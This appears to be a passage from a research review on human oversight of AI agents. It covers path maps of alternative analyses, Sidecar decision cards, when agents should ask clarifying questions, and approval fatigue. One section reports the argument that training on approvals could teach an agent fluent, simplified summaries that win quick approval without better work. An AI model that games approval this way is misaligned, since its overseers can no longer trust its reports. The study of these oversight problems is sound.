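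Seeing several analyses clearly reduced the influence of an extreme one, but it hardly widened the range of answers people considered plausible, even though the analyses disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative. Participants seem to have revised their best guess more readily than their certainty.

The weight of advice fell partly because of how it is measured. Suppose someone starts at 0, sees results of −4, 3 and 10, and ends at 3. Her weight of advice on the extreme result of 10 is only 0.3, but she has adopted the agent's middle result exactly. Five participants described anchoring on the middle result. A path map therefore protects well against one unusual analysis, but less well against a biased selection of analyses.

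In ordinary use, people would also have less to gain from seeing the other results than they did in the test, because an agent that shows one result would usually show a fairly typical one. The researchers departed from their registered plan when they removed very large and very small weights of advice, so the exact size of the effect is less certain.

Seeing nine analyses did not clearly help people more than seeing three. The group that saw nine put slightly less weight on extreme results (by 0.08) and took 26 seconds longer on average, but zero is well inside both intervals. Participants also reported slightly less useful effort with nine. The researchers consider a small sample of analyses a promising compromise. The experiment was too small to show which number is better, but their view is reasonable, mainly because three results are easier to read.

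People seldom came up with alternatives themselves. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 people named a specific change to the statistical model or its variables. This is the best argument for showing alternatives, because the usual advice to "review the agent's assumptions" relies on people being able to think of others.

About two thirds of participants preferred the display with several analyses. One wanted the AI to mark the combination it recommended but still show the others for comparison. Marking one would reintroduce the bias toward the AI's choice that the display had removed.

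The extra time is acceptable for an important analysis but not for routine work. At 138 seconds each, fifteen path maps a day would take about 35 minutes.

### Decision cards while the agent works

An agent can also reveal its choices as it makes them, while changing course is still easy. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents Sidecar, a panel beside the main conversation with an agent. A second model reads the agent's progress and produces two kinds of card. Decision cards show a choice that the user's request left open, such as the formula an agent used to work out how many dishes a party needs. Explore cards suggest directions the user might take next. Users can also discuss the work in the panel's own chat, which cannot change it.

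Sixteen employees of a large technology company used an agent with and without Sidecar. Half made short videos, and the others built small web applications. Each wait for the agent typically lasted a little over a minute. They spent 13% of their waiting time on other browser tabs with Sidecar and 35% without it. On seven-point scales, they reported feeling more involved in the agent's work with Sidecar (a median of 5 against 3.5) and considering more alternatives they wouldn't otherwise have thought of (6 against 4). They also found the work more mentally demanding (5 against 2.5).

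Six participants using Sidecar noticed a decision they didn't want before the agent had finished. One realised that the agent was building a game they didn't want. Without Sidecar, the same person had not understood what the agent was doing until they saw the finished screen.

Which choices a system should leave to the user depends on the user as well as the task. A designer with no coding background saw cards about an algorithm and said, "I just wanted a sign-up list with menu suggestions." She would have preferred to know where the agent got its spacing and fonts. She had deliberately delegated the algorithm, so asking her to judge it added work without producing a useful judgment.

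Sidecar also pre-drafts instructions, which users could place in the main agent's message box with a click. Participants placed 28 pieces of text there, half from suggestions and half from their own writing, and sent 14 of the 28 without further editing. A user may therefore notice a hidden choice because a model pointed it out, then use that model's wording to settle it.

The study can't show whether people's decisions were better or closer to their own preferences. It lasted one session, five participants mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest, and nobody had a real stake in the result. The comparison also removed the whole panel, so the chat may account for more of the effect than the cards.

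### Asking before starting

If an agent asks before it begins, it has no finished work to justify and the user has no default to accept. Asking can also improve results. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) tested this on software problems with important details removed. A system with separate agents for spotting missing information and writing code solved 69.4% of the problems, while a single agent solved 61.2%. An agent given complete instructions solved 70.8%, so asking closed about 85% of the gap caused by the missing details. The multi-agent system also asked fewer questions on simple tasks.

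Models still have difficulty knowing when to ask questions. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that they struggled to tell vague instructions from complete ones. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that methods that let the model decide whether to ask, including Edwards and Schuster's, often fail to ask necessary questions.

*From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), an engineering study, shows how hard it is to fix this with a simple rule. In the study, agents turned written briefs into specifications for software that works out where a part needs material. Letting the agents ask questions corrected all six of the main model's remaining misreadings, but also produced 45 questions about briefs that had left nothing out. The researchers then limited questions to items the agent had marked as assumptions. This stopped the needless questions but lost three correct outcomes, because the agent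 didn't ask about assumptions it had marked.

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks that measures whether agents ask about the facts that matter. For example, an agent might have to plan journeys for two vehicles. The person it works for knows that vehicle 1 must return by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40, but the agent's records don't include either time. Only vehicle 1's deadline changes the best plan.

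To put a value on each fact, the researchers calculate what an agent risks by not knowing it. A plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, or 1 if nobody could carry it out. The agent must choose one plan $x$ without knowing whether the fact holds, so the safest choice is the plan with the smallest loss in its worse case:

$$\text{value of asking} = \min_x \max\{\text{loss of } x \text{ if the fact holds},\ \text{loss of } x \text{ if it doesn't}\}$$

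Asking a question has no value if the same plan is best whatever the answer. In a task about blending sweets, a change in the price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the same blend is best at both prices, so the agent doesn't need to ask about it. A change in the price of maltose alters the best blend, and an agent that doesn't know about it risks a loss of 9.3%.

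When four models had to ask for missing facts, their first plans were impossible to carry out on 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had every fact from the start. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of similar-sounding facts that made no difference, so their questioning was only slightly better than indiscriminate. On one group of larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the relevant facts.

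In 79 sessions, nineteen participants played a person who had facts the agent lacked. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, often because they said only that the plan was wrong. A language model playing the same role left it out 7% of the time. Agents tested only on simulated users may therefore seem better at recovering from mistakes than they would be with people.

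Ask2Decide probably makes asking look harder than it is in an ordinary workplace. Its rules allow an answer only when the agent asks about a specific object, so "Are there any other constraints?" gets no answer. The owner of the furniture shop might give a very useful answer to that question. Participants also weren't experts in the tasks and worked from notes. The rule about specific questions may have made them more reticent than usual.

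Most of the missing items were facts or constraints, and only 9% changed what the plan should aim for. The same calculation could still help with judgment calls. If Northway were worse on both lateness and damage, the agent wouldn't need to ask the owner how to weigh them. An agent could run an analysis under each reasonable definition and interrupt only when the answers differ. It would still miss considerations it hadn't thought of, such as Swift being the only firm willing to carry a sofa upstairs.

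### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

These designs assume a user who is alert and knows the work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer," meaning that continued use of agents makes such users rarer.

They argue that an agent produces reasoning, plans and actions faster than anyone can read them, and that its repeated requests for approval lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. People who no longer do the task also lose practice at it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the machine takes over the routine work that kept operators skilled and leaves them the rare cases that need the most skill.

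Mitchell and her co-authors add that poor oversight could affect how agents are trained. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, training may favour fluent summaries and simplified plans that tired people approve quickly, and an agent could become better at getting approval without becoming better at the task.

The researchers propose several remedies. Users could record their own view before seeing the agent's, or decide for themselves whether to see its output. Organisations could rotate staff, have them regularly do the work without the agent, and plant known errors to check whether reviewers notice. The researchers acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the data.

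The argument about lost skill is plausible, but much of its evidence comes from older forms of automation or general AI use. The farm analysts mostly adopted an agent's randomly assigned preference within about an hour, which is too soon for lost skill to be the main explanation for deference. Lost skill is a bigger concern for matters of fact, where a reviewer has to recognise an error. Planted errors test for overreliance but not for deference.

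The practical objection is that frequent interruptions would cancel out the benefit of using an agent. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues call it untenable to interrupt users about every decision a request leaves open, and note that many people don't want to watch an agent work. In a session with forty actions, a 20-second question before each would take more than 13 minutes. Mitchell and her co-authors don't address this objection, though they answer three others: that people will adapt, that better tools will be enough, and that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary.

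The two positions are closer than they sound. Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies that include letting an agent act without approval within set limits and reviewing related actions in one batch. Fewer interruptions would also reduce approval fatigue. The positions still differ on when to involve the person. Showing alternatives afterwards lets the agent keep working, but the user sees a finished answer first. Asking beforehand lets the user form a view first, but it pauses the work, and the agent may ask a poor question. An agent could sensibly ask first about the few choices that express the user's priorities or lead to something irreversible, and show the others afterwards with their alternatives.

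### An empty field or a prefilled one

None of these agent studies compared an empty decision field with one the agent had already filled in. *Agentic Path Maps* compared one finished analysis with several, and the Sidecar study compared an agent with and without an extra panel. In the farm trial, every agent argued for a preferred option. The closest comparison is the theme-labelling experiment, which included an unaided group, but that task took about a minute and involved no agent, so its results can't be assumed to apply to agents.

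A direct trial would be fairly easy to run. Users would give an agent a realistic task that included one judgment call with two options. When the agent reached that decision, the software would randomly show the user an empty field, both options without a recommendation, or a field filled with the agent's choice. A coin flip would set the agent's choice for every user, including those who never saw it. Users with the empty field should match the coin flip about half the time. If users with the prefilled field matched it 70% of the time, a trial with about 90 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

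Researchers should also record how long people take and whether they can explain their choice to someone who disagrees. If the field starts empty, people who only want the agent to continue might answer hastily or ask another chatbot for an answer. Researchers could show one group the agent's choice after they have recorded their own, to measure how much of their first answer they keep.
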